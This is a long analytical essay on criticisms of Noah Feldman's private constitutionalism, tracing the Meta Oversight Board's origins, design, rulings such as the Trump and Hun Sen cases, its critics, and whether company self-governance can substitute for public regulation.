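# Criticisms of Noah Feldman's private constitutionalism in technology governance

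## What did Feldman propose, and what did Facebook build?

Noah Feldman is a constitutional lawyer at Harvard Law School. In January 2018 he proposed that Facebook (now Meta) set up an independent body, similar to a supreme court, to make final decisions on disputed posts. Facebook took up the idea and in May 2020 named the first members of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. Feldman later advised on the design of the Long-Term Benefit Trust of the AI company Anthropic, whose trustees can elect a majority of the company's directors.

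Private constitutionalism is a convenient name for the approach, in which a company with great power over the public limits itself with devices that states developed to limit rulers, such as courts, charters and separated powers. Most critics of the approach target the Board or self-regulation generally (rules and checks that a company or industry adopts voluntarily), rather than Feldman by name. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School has written critically about the Board since before it opened. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, followed its creation from inside Facebook for eighteen months and writes about it sympathetically, though with reservations.

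### How the idea reached Facebook

Before 2018 Feldman had worked on institutions for states. He had written a biography of James Madison, the chief designer of the US Constitution, and had advised on constitution-making in Iraq under American occupation and in Tunisia after the Arab Spring. He described how he moved from that work to Facebook in a 2020 talk to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance then based at Oxford, transcribed as *Noah Feldman, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, and Gillian Hadfield on the Design…* He was in California to speak about Madison at a Stanford seminar run by Michael McConnell, a former judge who later became one of the Board's first co-chairs. He was also talking to people at Facebook about content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, keep or restrict what users post. He connected the two subjects on a bike ride in the hills. Klonick (2021) quotes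 him in *Inside the Making of Facebook’s Supreme Court*: "it suddenly hit me: Facebook needs a Supreme Court."

Feldman was staying with Sheryl Sandberg, a college friend and Facebook's chief operating officer. He wrote the idea up and gave it to her, and she passed it to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive. In *The Facebook Oversight Board*, her longer academic account from 2020, Klonick mentions a group of scholars and civil-society organisations that wanted something similar. In their Santa Clara Principles, they asked platforms for timely appeals and, in the long run, independent outside review. Facebook was also working on the concept internally. Klonick observes that Feldman, unlike the others, was friends with Sandberg.

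The timing of Feldman's proposal also helped. Zuckerberg had thought for years about giving users some say, perhaps through elected representatives, and Facebook had tried referendums on its policies in 2009. In the first, 0.32 per cent of users voted, and the company quietly ended the scheme in 2012. With a court, Facebook could hand over some power without running elections, which Feldman called "devolution, without democratization".

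Feldman presented the plan to Facebook's directors in November 2018 and felt he was not convincing them. Some doubted that a court would do enough for the company's legitimacy, and others feared rulings against its business interests. Zuckerberg spoke in favor of the plan. Facebook's corporate structure lets him make such decisions alone, and he alone decided to create a court that would check his power.

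### The memos of 2018

Feldman made his case in two papers in early 2018, which Facebook later published with its June 2019 consultation report. His argument began with what he called "the pressure that the platforms face to limit expression" to satisfy committed advocacy groups (quoted in Douek 2024, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*). In a PBS interview, he said that people who object to a post lobby the company to remove it, and the company tends to listen because it wants to make a profit. If nobody argues as persistently for keeping posts up, removals will grow even though no one has decided to narrow speech. Feldman therefore proposed a body outside management with a formal commitment to free expression, which he called "an effective counterweight to censorship".

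He knew that a private court would look odd. In the memo he replied that national legal systems had themselves grown out of private courts run by notables or religious authorities, and he predicted that if the new tribunals did their job well, real courts would one day cite them. (Israel's Supreme Court has since mentioned the Board in a judgment, as Douek notes.)

The counterweight argument is about results, but Feldman also had a procedural aim. He wanted reasoned decisions that people would regard as legitimate, and he thought only a visibly independent, court-like body could deliver them. An authority has normative legitimacy if it deserves acceptance, and sociological legitimacy if people accept it, deservedly or not. In the 2020 talk Feldman said he meant the normative kind. His 2018 phrase, "widely understood as legitimate", sounds more like the sociological kind, and Douek thinks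 Facebook wanted that kind, a perception that its decisions deserved support. She points out that when Zuckerberg presented the plan, he mentioned free expression but dwelt on independence and on not concentrating too many decisions in his own teams.

Feldman and Facebook wanted the same institution for reasons that only partly overlapped. A Board that regularly told Facebook to remove more speech would have failed as a counterweight to censorship but might still have given the company everything it hoped for.

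### Why a company would limit itself

The memos concern one company's problem with speech. In the GovAI talk Feldman gave the more general theory.

Feldman began by questioning the assumption that courts and constitutions belong to governments while companies need some other kind of control. He called this divide artificial and said it cuts companies off from the field in which people have tried most seriously to manage social conflict. Liberal democracies have relied heavily on constitutional courts for fifty or sixty years to decide what people may say. Such a court is independent of the body whose decisions it reviews. It applies published principles and explains publicly how it weighed, for instance, dignity or safety against free expression. Feldman saw no reason why a corporation could not have one. However, a state's court is backed by a legal order, and a private court needs some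 other backing.

Feldman wanted a private version because he thought a handful of unelected founders and executives should not settle questions that affect billions of people. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as hate speech or how much nudity a picture may show, and a platform that crosses borders faces all of those disagreements at once. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who responded to the talk, agreed that this was a problem but doubted his solution. She said court-like procedures are so expensive that they shed only "little pinholes of light" on a system that removes billions of items a year, and that the norms ought to come from ordinary people. Feldman granted that his model relies on a small elite, but said that online votes attract jokers (he cited the British poll to name a ship, which Boaty McBoatface won) and that organised minorities can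 capture them. He argued that where mass voting works badly, the next best source of legitimacy is publicly stated reasons that the press and advocacy groups can attack, though this is "very far from perfect".

Feldman argues that self-interest sustains the private court. Critics often told him that Facebook had created the Board for its own benefit. He agreed, and added that executives who thought otherwise would have breached their duties to shareholders. He challenged anyone to name a person or entity that had ever given up power without believing it would gain more by doing so. Even dictators have reason to share power, since those who refuse often end up dead. His claim about why power is given up is a bold one to make about all of history, but his argument requires only that an institution created for selfish reasons can still be useful.

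The theory's riskiest claim is its answer to why anyone should trust the result. Feldman said that the company is trying to gain trust, and that under present scrutiny it can do so only by actually sharing power. He himself raised the objection that the best strategy might be to appear to give something up while keeping it. He called whether companies can get away with that "an empirical proposition", and he believed it had become much harder than it was a quarter of a century earlier.

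Feldman's conclusion depends on his claim that a façade would not be enough to win trust, but his only evidence for it was general scepticism about technology companies. If a façade were enough, then by his own account of why the powerful give things up, a company would have good reason to build one.

### The Board as built

In the first half of 2019, Facebook consulted some 650 people from 88 countries through workshops, roundtables and town halls. Participants in the main workshops tried out mock cases. One concerned a yearbook photo of a smiling girl with a thought bubble reading "Kill All Men", which Facebook had removed as hate speech. In New York, 60 per cent of participants voted to restore it, compared with 40 per cent in Nairobi.

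Facebook published a charter in September 2019, which some of its employees called the constitution, and detailed bylaws in January 2020. The Board was meant to have about forty members. It began with twenty, including a former prime minister of Denmark and a Nobel peace laureate, and according to Douek it had never had more than twenty-three by 2024. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. Facebook chose the co-chairs and then worked with them to choose the other initial members. Under the charter, the Board is to select later members itself.

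Members receive six-figure salaries for about fifteen hours' work a week. A trust pays them so that Facebook does not do so directly. Facebook set up the trust with an irrevocable $130 million and has since added to it. The trustees can dismiss members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide cases. Klonick notes that this separation is limited, because Facebook appoints the trustees and nobody can amend the charter without the company's consent.

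In each case the Board asks whether Facebook's decision fits the company's content policies and stated values, with particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. Facebook writes both the policies and the values. The Board's ruling on a particular post is binding, and Facebook has promised to carry it out unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also make policy recommendations, which Facebook must answer publicly but need not follow. "Binding" means less here than it would in a state court, because the charter contains no enforcement mechanism. Douek describes the rulings as having force only for as long as the company agrees that they do.

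The Board could not review many of Facebook's decisions. At first, users could appeal only when the company had removed a post. In April 2021 Facebook began letting them appeal when it had left one up. As of 2024 the Board still had no general power to review decisions about accounts, groups, events or advertising, or about how widely the platform spreads a post. Facebook could refer some of these matters to the Board, as it did with its suspension of Donald Trump. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, had written in the 2019 Facebook report that the Board was not designed to hear decisions about how posts were ranked in the News Feed or about artificial intelligence.

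### How a case runs

A user who has lost every appeal inside Facebook receives a reference number, takes it to the Board's website and explains in writing why the company was wrong. Facebook can also refer cases itself. Facebook estimated that up to 200,000 posts a day would become eligible for appeal, so a committee of Board members selects a few. A panel of five anonymous members decides each case, and one of them must come from the region that the post mainly concerns. The panel holds no oral hearing. It reads statements from the user and the company, may consult outside experts, and sends a draft decision to the full Board, which must approve it by majority vote.

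One of the first cases, decided in January 2021, came from France. Klonick reports that a user in a public group of half a million members posted a video with a complaint that the French government would not authorise hydroxychloroquine, an anti-malarial drug, together with an antibiotic as a treatment for COVID-19. The user falsely called the combination a cure. Facebook removed the post because it feared that people would medicate themselves. Some panellists, who had lived in places with a lot of disinformation about the disease, agreed with the removal. Others saw the post as a citizen's request for a change of policy. The panel decided the case on whether the post was likely to cause direct harm. It judged the risk low because nobody in France could buy the combination over the counter. It voted to restore the post and encouraged Facebook to attach a link to better information.

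The bylaws then gave Facebook seven days to restore the post, which was the only part of the decision it had to carry out. The company could judge for itself whether to restore other posts with the same content in a similar context. It had thirty days to respond publicly to the policy advice, which it could reject. The case is close to what Feldman had in mind in 2018, where a company removes something out of caution and outsiders put it back and explain why.

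### Feldman as adviser

Feldman helped build the Board he defends. According to the 2019 report, he advised Facebook on it throughout its development. His faculty profile, Harvard Law School's *Noah Feldman*, lists Facebook and eBay as clients of his consultancy, Ethical Compass. The biography in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Noah Feldman* describes his business as helping such clients by "creating and implementing new governance solutions". He was still advising Facebook in May 2021, when he said in Harvard Law Today's interview *Did Facebook’s Oversight Board get the Trump decision right* that he was "really proud of the Oversight Board".

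He has not hidden the connection, which the interview and both biographies state. But as a designer of the Board he has a stake in its reputation, Facebook was his client, and the service he sells also depends on the idea that companies can credibly bind themselves. In the 2020 talk, he said he was toying with founding a body that companies could hire to review their decisions about AI.

Few people who know the Board well were entirely independent of it. Douek consulted with Facebook's team as a graduate student. Klonick took no money from the company but relied on it for access, which she suspected it had granted partly to win over elite opinion.

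Feldman's interest matters most for his claim that companies can no longer get away with only pretending to share power. He designed the arrangement and had Facebook as a client, so his word is weak evidence for that claim, and the Board's record is better. His interest does not weaken his arguments that the line between public and private institutions is artificial and that executives should not decide alone what billions of people may say, because readers can judge those arguments for themselves.

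## Has the Oversight Board done what Feldman said it would?

Feldman wanted a counterweight to censorship, and on a simple count he got one. Douek tallied the Board's decisions up to June 2023. In all but three of the cases where the Board overturned Meta, it ordered the company to restore a post. Excluding the case of Donald Trump, the Board had wanted a post removed only eight times.

The count is weak evidence about speech on the platform as a whole. The Board issued forty-five decisions in its first three years, while Meta was acting on about 35 million pieces of content a day in late 2022. Meta can apply a ruling to matching posts, but neither Meta nor the Board has published how many posts this affects. The Board also accepted appeals only against removals at first, which tilted its early cases towards restoring posts.

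Feldman set a harder test in 2018, when he wrote that constitutional courts "openly address difficult cases, and so derive credit and legitimacy from being principled". Most of the argument about the Board's record is over whether it has met that test.

### What Douek hoped for and what she found

Before the Board existed, Douek (2019) argued in *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* that it would hear too few cases to give users due process and lacked the standing to settle speech norms for the whole world. She thought it could be useful in a more modest role, by exposing blind spots and inertia in how Facebook made its rules. It could also reason in public about disputed posts, so that people who disliked a rule might still come to accept it.

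By 2024 she thought the Board had shown independence and done the first job better than its many early critics expected. In one of its first cases, Meta admitted it had been wrong to remove a post on breast cancer symptoms, restored it and asked the Board to drop the case. The Board refused, because otherwise Meta could escape review by conceding. In another case the Board overturned Meta's decision because the company's rule breached international human rights law, although the charter does not tell the Board to apply that law directly.

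Some of the reforms the Board won were basic. It had to recommend that Meta translate its content rules into Punjabi, and it discovered that Meta had mislaid an internal policy for three years. Campaigners had sought other reforms for years. Meta commissioned an outside review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. It also agreed to notify users when it removed their posts at a government's informal request.

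The Board also obtained information by questioning Meta. Meta fully answered 86 per cent of the Board's questions in 2022, but the Board cannot compel it to answer. Meta sometimes misled the Board, most notably about "cross-check", a separate review process for prominent users that had grown to include millions of accounts. The press reported this widely, and Meta then asked the Board to review the programme. Meta also refused to publish a report on how it had enforced its rules during the pandemic, and it withdrew a request for advice on the war in Ukraine against the Board's wishes.

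### Reasons, results and hard questions

Douek thinks the Board has largely failed at the second job, public reasoning. It tests almost every decision against international human rights law, which requires restrictions on speech to rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. That test binds states. A platform cannot jail anyone, but it can adjust what people see far more finely than a government can, and it has business and speech interests of its own. So someone has to work out how the test should change when a company applies it. The Board called this its "principal task" in an early decision, but Douek finds that it has never really attempted it.

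Douek's best illustration is a run of cases about warning screens, which hide an image until the user clicks through. In June 2022 the Board approved a screen over a graphic video from Sudan. Five months later it told Meta that human rights law ruled out a screen over a photograph of what appeared to be a dead body in a Ukrainian street. The Board cited no authority for this and did not discuss the Sudan case, though it listed it among its sources. In 2023 it approved a screen over footage of Armenian prisoners and casualties, with little explanation beyond saying that the Ukrainian image had been less graphic. Douek accepts that the three results may be compatible, but a moderator faced with a fourth image would have little idea what to do.

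Douek also objects to how the Board measures success. It tracks whether Meta carries out its advice, but has rarely asked whether that advice leaves users or the public better off. Even as measures of compliance, the figures make both organisations look better than they should. When the Board asked Meta to increase its investment in digital literacy, Meta promised to continue its existing programmes and classed the recommendation as implemented in full. The Board also says it has "overturned" Meta in cases where the company had already changed its mind. Meta judged its own original decision wrong in 32 of the 50 cases shortlisted in 2022. In 2023 the Board published some data on effects, which showed that Meta was sending more posts to human reviewers. Douek considers that a benefit only if the extra review leads to better outcomes.

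This is a demanding standard, since decades of research have not settled how hate speech laws affect hate speech. Douek admits that the effects of speech rules are hard to measure, but she complains that the Board has shown little interest in trying.

Her third criticism is that the Board avoids the most controversial questions. In July 2022 Meta asked whether its policy on COVID-19 misinformation was still appropriate. Nine months later the Board told Meta to keep the policy and start reassessing each of the 80 claims it was removing. Douek thought Meta had asked the Board to do that reassessment. When a case raised the old dispute over nudity, the Board told Meta to define "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" but did not propose any.

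### The Trump suspension

The pattern began with the Board's most famous case. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the US Capitol, then asked the Board what to do about his account and how to treat political leaders in general. On 5 May the Board upheld the suspension but condemned the open-ended penalty as "standardless" and gave Facebook six months to reconsider it.

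Feldman was delighted, and told Harvard Law Today that the Board had done what he envisioned from the beginning. Lawyers call the move a remand, in which a reviewing court finds fault with a decision and sends it back to whoever made it. He thought people who said the Board had "punted" did not recognise it as a remand. He had never believed the Board was well suited to making policy in the first instance. He also accepted a comparison with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court established its power to strike down laws but did not order the government to reverse course. His only reservation was about the six months, which looked to him like a compromise.

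Douek (2021), in *It's Not Over. The Oversight Board's Trump Decision Is Just the Start*, objected to the decision without taking a side on whether Trump should return. She liked much of it, including its demand for clearer rules on penalties. But she thought the Board existed to make hard decisions like this one, and that it had given Facebook almost no guidance. It did not say whether a permanent ban could ever be proportionate, and it almost entirely avoided the second question, about political leaders, which she considered more important. She agreed with the minority of the panel that had wanted to set minimum criteria.

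She also thought the comparison with courts failed here. A court leaves policy to legislatures and governments because voters can, at least in theory, punish them for it. Nobody can vote Zuckerberg out, and Facebook had kept growing through years of controversy, so a remand returned the choice to the person the Board was supposed to restrain. *Marbury* mattered because the Supreme Court's power was in doubt, whereas everyone agreed that the Board could decide Trump's case. Besides, the suspension was indefinite partly because Facebook was waiting for the Board.

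Feldman's defence works reasonably well for the penalty. It does not explain the Board's silence on political leaders, because Facebook had asked for advice on that question, and non-binding advice would have left the policy choice with the company. Feldman also argued that this was a lot to ask of a brand-new institution, and Douek accepted that a young and fragile Board might have needed time. That excuse is weaker for the COVID-19 and nudity cases, which came one to two years later.

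The case also showed the limits of the Board's power to get information from Facebook. The company refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. It would not discuss, for example, how its News Feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. It did say that it had never applied its exemption for newsworthy posts to Trump, which Douek found extraordinary, but she later noted that Facebook had given the Board incorrect answers about its use of that exemption. The Board's boldest recommendation was that Facebook examine its own part in the false story of election fraud, which the company declined to do in any meaningful way. Douek said in a podcast quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2021) that few of Facebook's responses to the other recommendations went beyond "the bare minimum".

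### Why the Board won respect anyway

Despite these failings, newspapers report the Board's decisions much as they report court decisions, and the main legal databases include them. Douek concludes that the Board has gained sociological legitimacy, meaning that people accept it, but has not shown that it has made online speech any better.

She explains this by the Board's incentives. Meta could start ignoring the Board tomorrow, so the Board needs enough public support to make that damaging for Meta. It has to look tough to win that support, but if it is too tough, Meta will ignore it, and it will look weak and lose the support it had. Scolding Meta for poor procedure is safe because it sounds severe but leaves the contentious choice to somebody else. One Board member has described the dilemma openly: "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely".

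In her account, the public rewards this behaviour. People disagree deeply about what content moderation should achieve, but most dislike the idea of Zuckerberg deciding alone. A body that consults widely and publishes its reasons therefore gets credit as an improvement, and few people check the results. Reporters cover the Board's rebukes of Meta but mostly ignore the company's response, which determines whether anything changes.

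This is plausible but hard to test. Members who sincerely shared Feldman's view of their role would often behave the same way, as Douek acknowledged in 2021. Her evidence of acceptance comes mostly from journalists, academics and campaigners, and it is unclear how much of their respect for the Board has carried over to Meta. She observes that Meta seemed to receive no less criticism for reinstating Trump than Twitter and YouTube did, though neither of those companies had gone through a comparable process.

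Her findings partly support Feldman's bet that a company can no longer win trust by merely pretending to share power. She thinks Meta could not have gained the credit it wanted without making the Board truly independent. But independence over a narrow range of issues was enough to gain it, so Feldman seems to have been too hopeful about how much power a company would have to give up.

### Klonick's view and the 2026 figures

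Klonick was more hopeful than Douek from the start. In 2020 she called the Board a step towards empowering users by involving them in platform governance. In August 2026 she discussed the Board's record on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino 2026). Kenji Yoshino is a constitutional lawyer at New York University and a member of the Board.

Klonick said the common complaint that the Board takes too few cases was misguided, because many disputed decisions are plain errors that Meta is happy to reverse. She was surprised by the value of the Board's recommendations, which send a signal to the company and bring outside groups together. Around the Board's fifth anniversary, many groups that had once been sceptical told her they loved it, as did senior people at Meta who had earlier opposed it.

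Klonick's answer addresses the worry that most users will never get a hearing, but Douek had already given up on most users getting one in 2019. Douek wants more cases because the Board can develop consistent principles only by deciding cases and reconciling them. She also thinks institutions too easily win the kind of praise Klonick heard. Douek had written that the substance of the Board's work was of little benefit to Meta, but according to Klonick, Meta's policy team values the Board because it does "incredibly hard thinking for them".

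Yoshino also thought the recommendations had mattered more than the rulings, citing the labels on manipulated media that Meta introduced after a case involving Joe Biden. But his account of the Hun Sen case is the best evidence that the rulings bind. In June 2023 the Board ordered Meta to take down a speech in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had wanted to leave it up. Yoshino said Board members held their breath, fearing that Hun Sen would throw Facebook out of the country or shut down the internet there. Meta obeyed the order. The Board also called for the suspension of Hun Sen's accounts, but that was only advice. The Board made a hard decision with real consequences for the company, although it did so by removing speech, which is the opposite of what Feldman created it for.

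By the time of the podcast, the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had adopted over 75 per cent of the recommendations wholly or partly. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives a total of 326 recommendations answered by the end of 2025.

The Board has clearly sped up since 2023, though this may be partly due to the "summary decisions" it introduced that June. The adoption rate is harder to interpret because it counts a new definition in the rulebook the same as an inquiry into bias, and it doesn't separate out changes Meta would have made anyway. Turner also reports that, after the Board's guidance, the share of users whom Meta notified about removals requested by governments rose over a year by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. People now know more about why their posts disappeared,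 but nobody has shown whether governments ask for fewer removals or Meta resists more of them.

### Did the model grow?

All these figures concern the part of Meta's business that the company let the Board see. Douek considers that part extremely limited, and since 2019 she has compared the Board with courts under authoritarian rulers. She meant the comparison to describe unchecked power, not to pass moral judgement. Such rulers often tolerate fairly independent judges because courts lend a regime some legitimacy, reassure investors and draw controversy away from the ruler. They limit the risk by keeping the courts away from whatever matters most to the regime. Douek thinks Meta accepted a fairly independent Board for the same reasons and limited it in the same way.

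Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, then a doctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, made a similar point at Feldman's GovAI talk in 2020, listing harms that the Board could not address. Feldman replied that constitutional courts gain their power gradually, and that no company would have accepted a stronger body at the start.

The second half of his reply is believable, given how reluctant Facebook's directors were to accept even this Board. The first half amounts to a prediction, which has partly come true over six years. Users gained the right to appeal against posts that Meta leaves up. The Board now also covers Threads, Meta's newer text-based network. Turner reports that the Board is reviewing Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time and has decided its first case about a celebrity endorsement faked with AI.

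The Board drove some of this growth itself by using individual cases to make recommendations about whole systems. Meta has said that these recommendations went further than it anticipated, but they remain advisory, and Meta consented to the wider jurisdiction. In 2024 Douek saw few signs of further expansion. She was somewhat too pessimistic, as the account review shows. But none of these additions gives the Board binding power over how Meta ranks and spreads posts, which critics consider more consequential than the fate of any single post. Membership has not grown. In 2023 the Board decided that the optimal number was twenty-six rather than the planned forty, and in 2026 it had twenty members.

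The model has not spread to other companies either. In 2021 Feldman thought that if people came to see the Board as a success, other platforms might build their own, join an industry-wide body or at least borrow its ideas. Klonick told Frazier and colleagues that several had considered it, and that she had talked to people at TikTok and YouTube. They declined mainly because their reputations were not suffering the way Meta's was in 2018. Yoshino had also approached companies, and found that they worried about confidentiality and did not want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read the Board's published opinions for free, and some told him that they did.

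The borrowing Feldman mentioned has happened to some extent. The refusals fit his theory that the powerful give up power only when they expect to gain by it. But this means companies adopt private constitutionalism as a remedy for a reputational crisis, and a company can hold great power over the public without ever having one.

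## Can a company's own institution stand in for public regulation?

A legislature can regulate a powerful company at any time, whether or not the company is worried about its reputation. Many critics therefore care less about how well the Oversight Board decides cases than about the public regulation it might replace. They fear that it reduces the pressure on lawmakers to act, that it governs people who never agreed to it, and that Meta can abandon it at will.

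### Does the Board take pressure off lawmakers?

Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who turned against the company, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa attacked the Board in Time in early 2021, soon after Facebook asked it to rule on Trump's suspension. They called it "an illusion disguised as a remedy" that gave harmful decisions "a veil of legitimacy". They wanted laws instead that would make engineers and executives personally liable for harm, limit what businesses may do with personal data, and break up the largest technology companies.

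McNamee and Ressa expected the Board to recommend Trump's return, which they thought Facebook wanted for business reasons. They were wrong, but their main argument doesn't depend on how the Board rules. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, explained why in an interview with Molly Wood, *Is the Facebook Oversight Board something anyone actually needs?* She called the Board "a great deflector". If it upholds a decision, Facebook can present the decision as more legitimate, and if it overturns one, Facebook can say that outsiders have scrutinised it. Meanwhile, people argue about one man's account instead of the business model, which Schaake blamed for the harm. She even opposed giving such boards legal standards to meet, because she thought that would distract from bringing technology companies under democratic law.

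In *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020), the advocacy group Accountable Tech made the stronger claim that Zuckerberg had "successfully staved off existential threats to his empire" by promising a court that did not yet exist. The group traced the idea to Feldman's paper but directed its criticism at Facebook. It quoted the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan, who objected that the Board would have no say over the algorithms that amplify or muffle posts, which he called "the real power of Facebook". Emily Bell, a journalism professor at Columbia, told the journalism review CJR that the experts in constitutional law and human rights who had joined the Board were now "within the Facebook corporate tent" and lost to the wider debate about regulation.

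In 2020, Fischer told Feldman that she admired much of the Board's design but warned that the Board might distract regulators from Facebook's most harmful activities. According to GovAI's transcript, Feldman said he agreed with "95%" of her remarks, but he defended only the Board's narrow mandate and did not respond to the warning about regulators.

Yoshino did respond to it, in August 2026. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had seen no evidence that the Board had acted as a "heat shield" for Meta or had slowed the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. He had worried about this before he joined, and had repeatedly asked his interviewers whether the Board's rulings would bind the company. He now sees no need to choose between the Board and regulation, since some problems need a legislature. For example, if a rule would put any company that adopted it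 alone at a disadvantage, only a law can make all of them adopt it. Yoshino's support for regulation also suggests that joining the Board does not silence everyone, contrary to Bell's fear.

The timing of the EU's Digital Services Act supports Yoshino. The European Commission proposed the law in December 2020, two months after the Board began accepting cases, and the EU adopted it in 2022. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from the systems that recommend posts. The Board has no binding power over those systems. So the Board did not stop Europe from regulating what critics most wanted regulated.

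But nobody knows whether the law would have come sooner or been stricter without the Board. The United States passed no comparable law in those years, though there were reasons for this other than the Board. The First Amendment limits how Congress can regulate lawful speech, and a 1996 law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

Comparisons can't easily show whether the Board has led regulators to go easier on Meta, because it opened everywhere at once and laws aimed at Meta usually cover its rivals too. Documents would be the best evidence. If Meta's lobbyists offered the Board as a reason to drop a provision, and officials accepted it, that would prove the critics right. If officials' records showed that they ignored the Board or borrowed its methods for their laws, the charge would look weak. Meta does promote the Board in this way. In March 2026 Turner described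 it as a model that regulators "are increasingly looking to". That doesn't show whether any regulator has gone easier on Meta as a result, and Yoshino is poorly placed to know, because a Board member would not normally see the company's lobbying.

Feldman did not claim in the 2020 talk that his model replaces law. He said that the Board would not solve all of Facebook's problems and that states can shut Facebook down. He came closer to claiming that private bodies could replace public ones when he discussed private regulators for whole industries. He suggested that these regulators could do work like a government agency's more efficiently and keep more secrets, and that they would avoid political interference and the tendency of officials "to always be as conservative as possible to avoid criticism". He offered this as one option among several, but a company could use every one of those points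 to argue against a new public agency.

Anupam Chander, a law professor then at Georgetown, gave a better reason for having both. *A Facebook Supreme Court?* (Chander, 2019) compared the planned Board with other ways of deciding what may stay on Facebook, including leaving it to Zuckerberg, popular votes, software or the state. He thought state control was slow and expensive, and dangerous where governments dismiss opposition as "fake news". In the United States, it would also be hard to apply to lawful speech.

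The laws that McNamee and Ressa want would barely affect the Board's work. A privacy statute or the break-up of Meta would not settle whether a moderator should put a warning screen over a photograph of a dead body. If the Board and public regulation compete at all, they compete for political attention, and it is much harder to show that the Board has distracted legislators than that it has blocked a law.

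### Who agreed to be governed this way?

Even if the Board did not interfere with lawmakers, it would still have to justify its authority over people who never chose it. Hadfield raised this with Feldman in 2020. She thought the power of technology companies called for something like a new Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that limited the English king, but she was not sure that making a private company democratic was feasible or desirable. She worried that a court would move decisions further from ordinary people.

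Legal scholars use the term digital constitutionalism for attempts to limit power online with constitutional principles, whether a state or a company holds that power. Feldman's proposal is one example, and the work of Nicolas Suzor, an Australian law professor and one of the Board's first members, is another. Suzor argues that platforms should govern by clear and predictable rules that apply equally to everyone. He also ties legitimacy to consent and concedes that terms of service are a poor way to obtain it. Edoardo Celeste, another scholar in the field, has observed that Facebook's terms imitate constitutional language about rights, principles and duties but do little to limit the company that wrote them.

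More critical scholars think the Board has the same defect, because a panel of experts who apply published principles can make a company's power more orderly without giving users any part in it. The comparison with Feldman's earlier work in Tunisia is awkward for him, because voters there elected the assembly that wrote the new constitution. Facebook consulted several hundred people but wrote the Board's charter itself and kept a veto over amendments.

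The judges of most constitutional courts are also unelected, as Feldman could point out. But they apply a constitution that the public can change, usually through its representatives, whereas users cannot change the charter.

Feldman replied to Hadfield that the democratic alternative had been tried. He called Facebook's experiment with user votes "an utter disaster", partly because too few people took part. Chander's account of the rules suggests that users were less to blame. A proposal to change the terms of service went to a vote if it attracted 7,000 comments, but the result bound Facebook only if 30 per cent of active users voted. In December 2012 Facebook asked users about two changes, one of which would abolish the votes. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 88 per cent opposed the changes. Facebook made them anyway, because a binding result required about 300 million votes.

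Turnout was below a tenth of one per cent, and Feldman is right that a vote that small is a poor measure of what a billion people want. But few people will bother to vote when their votes almost certainly won't count. The experiment shows that this scheme failed. It is weak evidence about schemes with a reachable threshold, or about methods other than mass voting.

Hadfield suggested instead that machine learning could infer users' norms from the enormous volume of their reactions, and that groups within a platform could live by different rules, so that people could choose among them. Feldman doubted the first idea, saying that people had been trying to bring the public into decisions since Plato and Aristotle and that the problem was probably harder than building AI. He defended common rules for the whole platform by arguing that nobody could draw the boundaries between cultures, since women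 in Saudi Arabia, for instance, disagree among themselves about the veil. Neither had a working alternative in 2020, so Feldman fell back on reasons that the public can read and criticize.

Feldman used Brexit to illustrate the value of openness. He argued that British voters came to see European regulation as illegitimate partly because they could not see how officials made it and so could not criticise it properly. The example helps his case for openness, but it also shows that his substitute for public regulation lacks a vote. British voters who disliked European regulation could vote to leave, and did, while a Facebook user who finds a Board decision badly reasoned can write an article about it or close an account.

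Feldman called the Board's members accountable "in the sense that they give reasons" and that others can criticise them, while the company cannot easily remove them. People usually also expect accountability to mean that somebody can act on a bad explanation, for example by reversing the decision or dismissing the person who made it. Judges are hard to dismiss too, but a legislature that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can rewrite the statute, whereas only Meta can rewrite a Facebook rule that the Board has interpreted.

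Public criticism can influence the Board, which needs a good reputation, as Douek argued. Members who ignored every objection would soon lose that reputation. The Board also faces more criticism than Facebook's moderators did when they decided alone and gave few reasons. But criticism gives the public influence without authority, and that influence depends on a company that is free to disregard it.

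### What happens when the founder changes his mind?

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with "community notes", which users write and rate. The company also loosened its rules on contentious subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Zuckerberg said that earlier moderation had produced "too much censorship". The announcement surprised the Board. In April it rebuked Meta for acting "hastily", according to the Reuters reporters Rooprai and Singh. It also urged the company to consider the "potential adverse effects", according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

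The episode is uncomfortable for Feldman, even though Zuckerberg's reason resembled Feldman's own wish for a counterweight to censorship. Zuckerberg made the largest move in that direction since 2018 without the court, which then criticised him for it. Whatever the merits of the new rules, he had again decided by himself what billions of people may say, a decision Feldman had called far too important to leave to him.

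The charter does not oblige Meta to consult the Board before rewriting its policies, and Yoshino says that Meta has always obeyed the Board's rulings. The overhaul shows how much Meta can change without breaking its word to the Board.

The Board's funding is less secure than its rulings. Douek wrote in 2024 that the Board exists "at the whim of its creator". Its critics saw the danger early because the bylaws promised up-front funding for at least six years and nothing definite after that. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. According to the Sun Journal, Meta never said how much it would provide in the future. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for the next three years.

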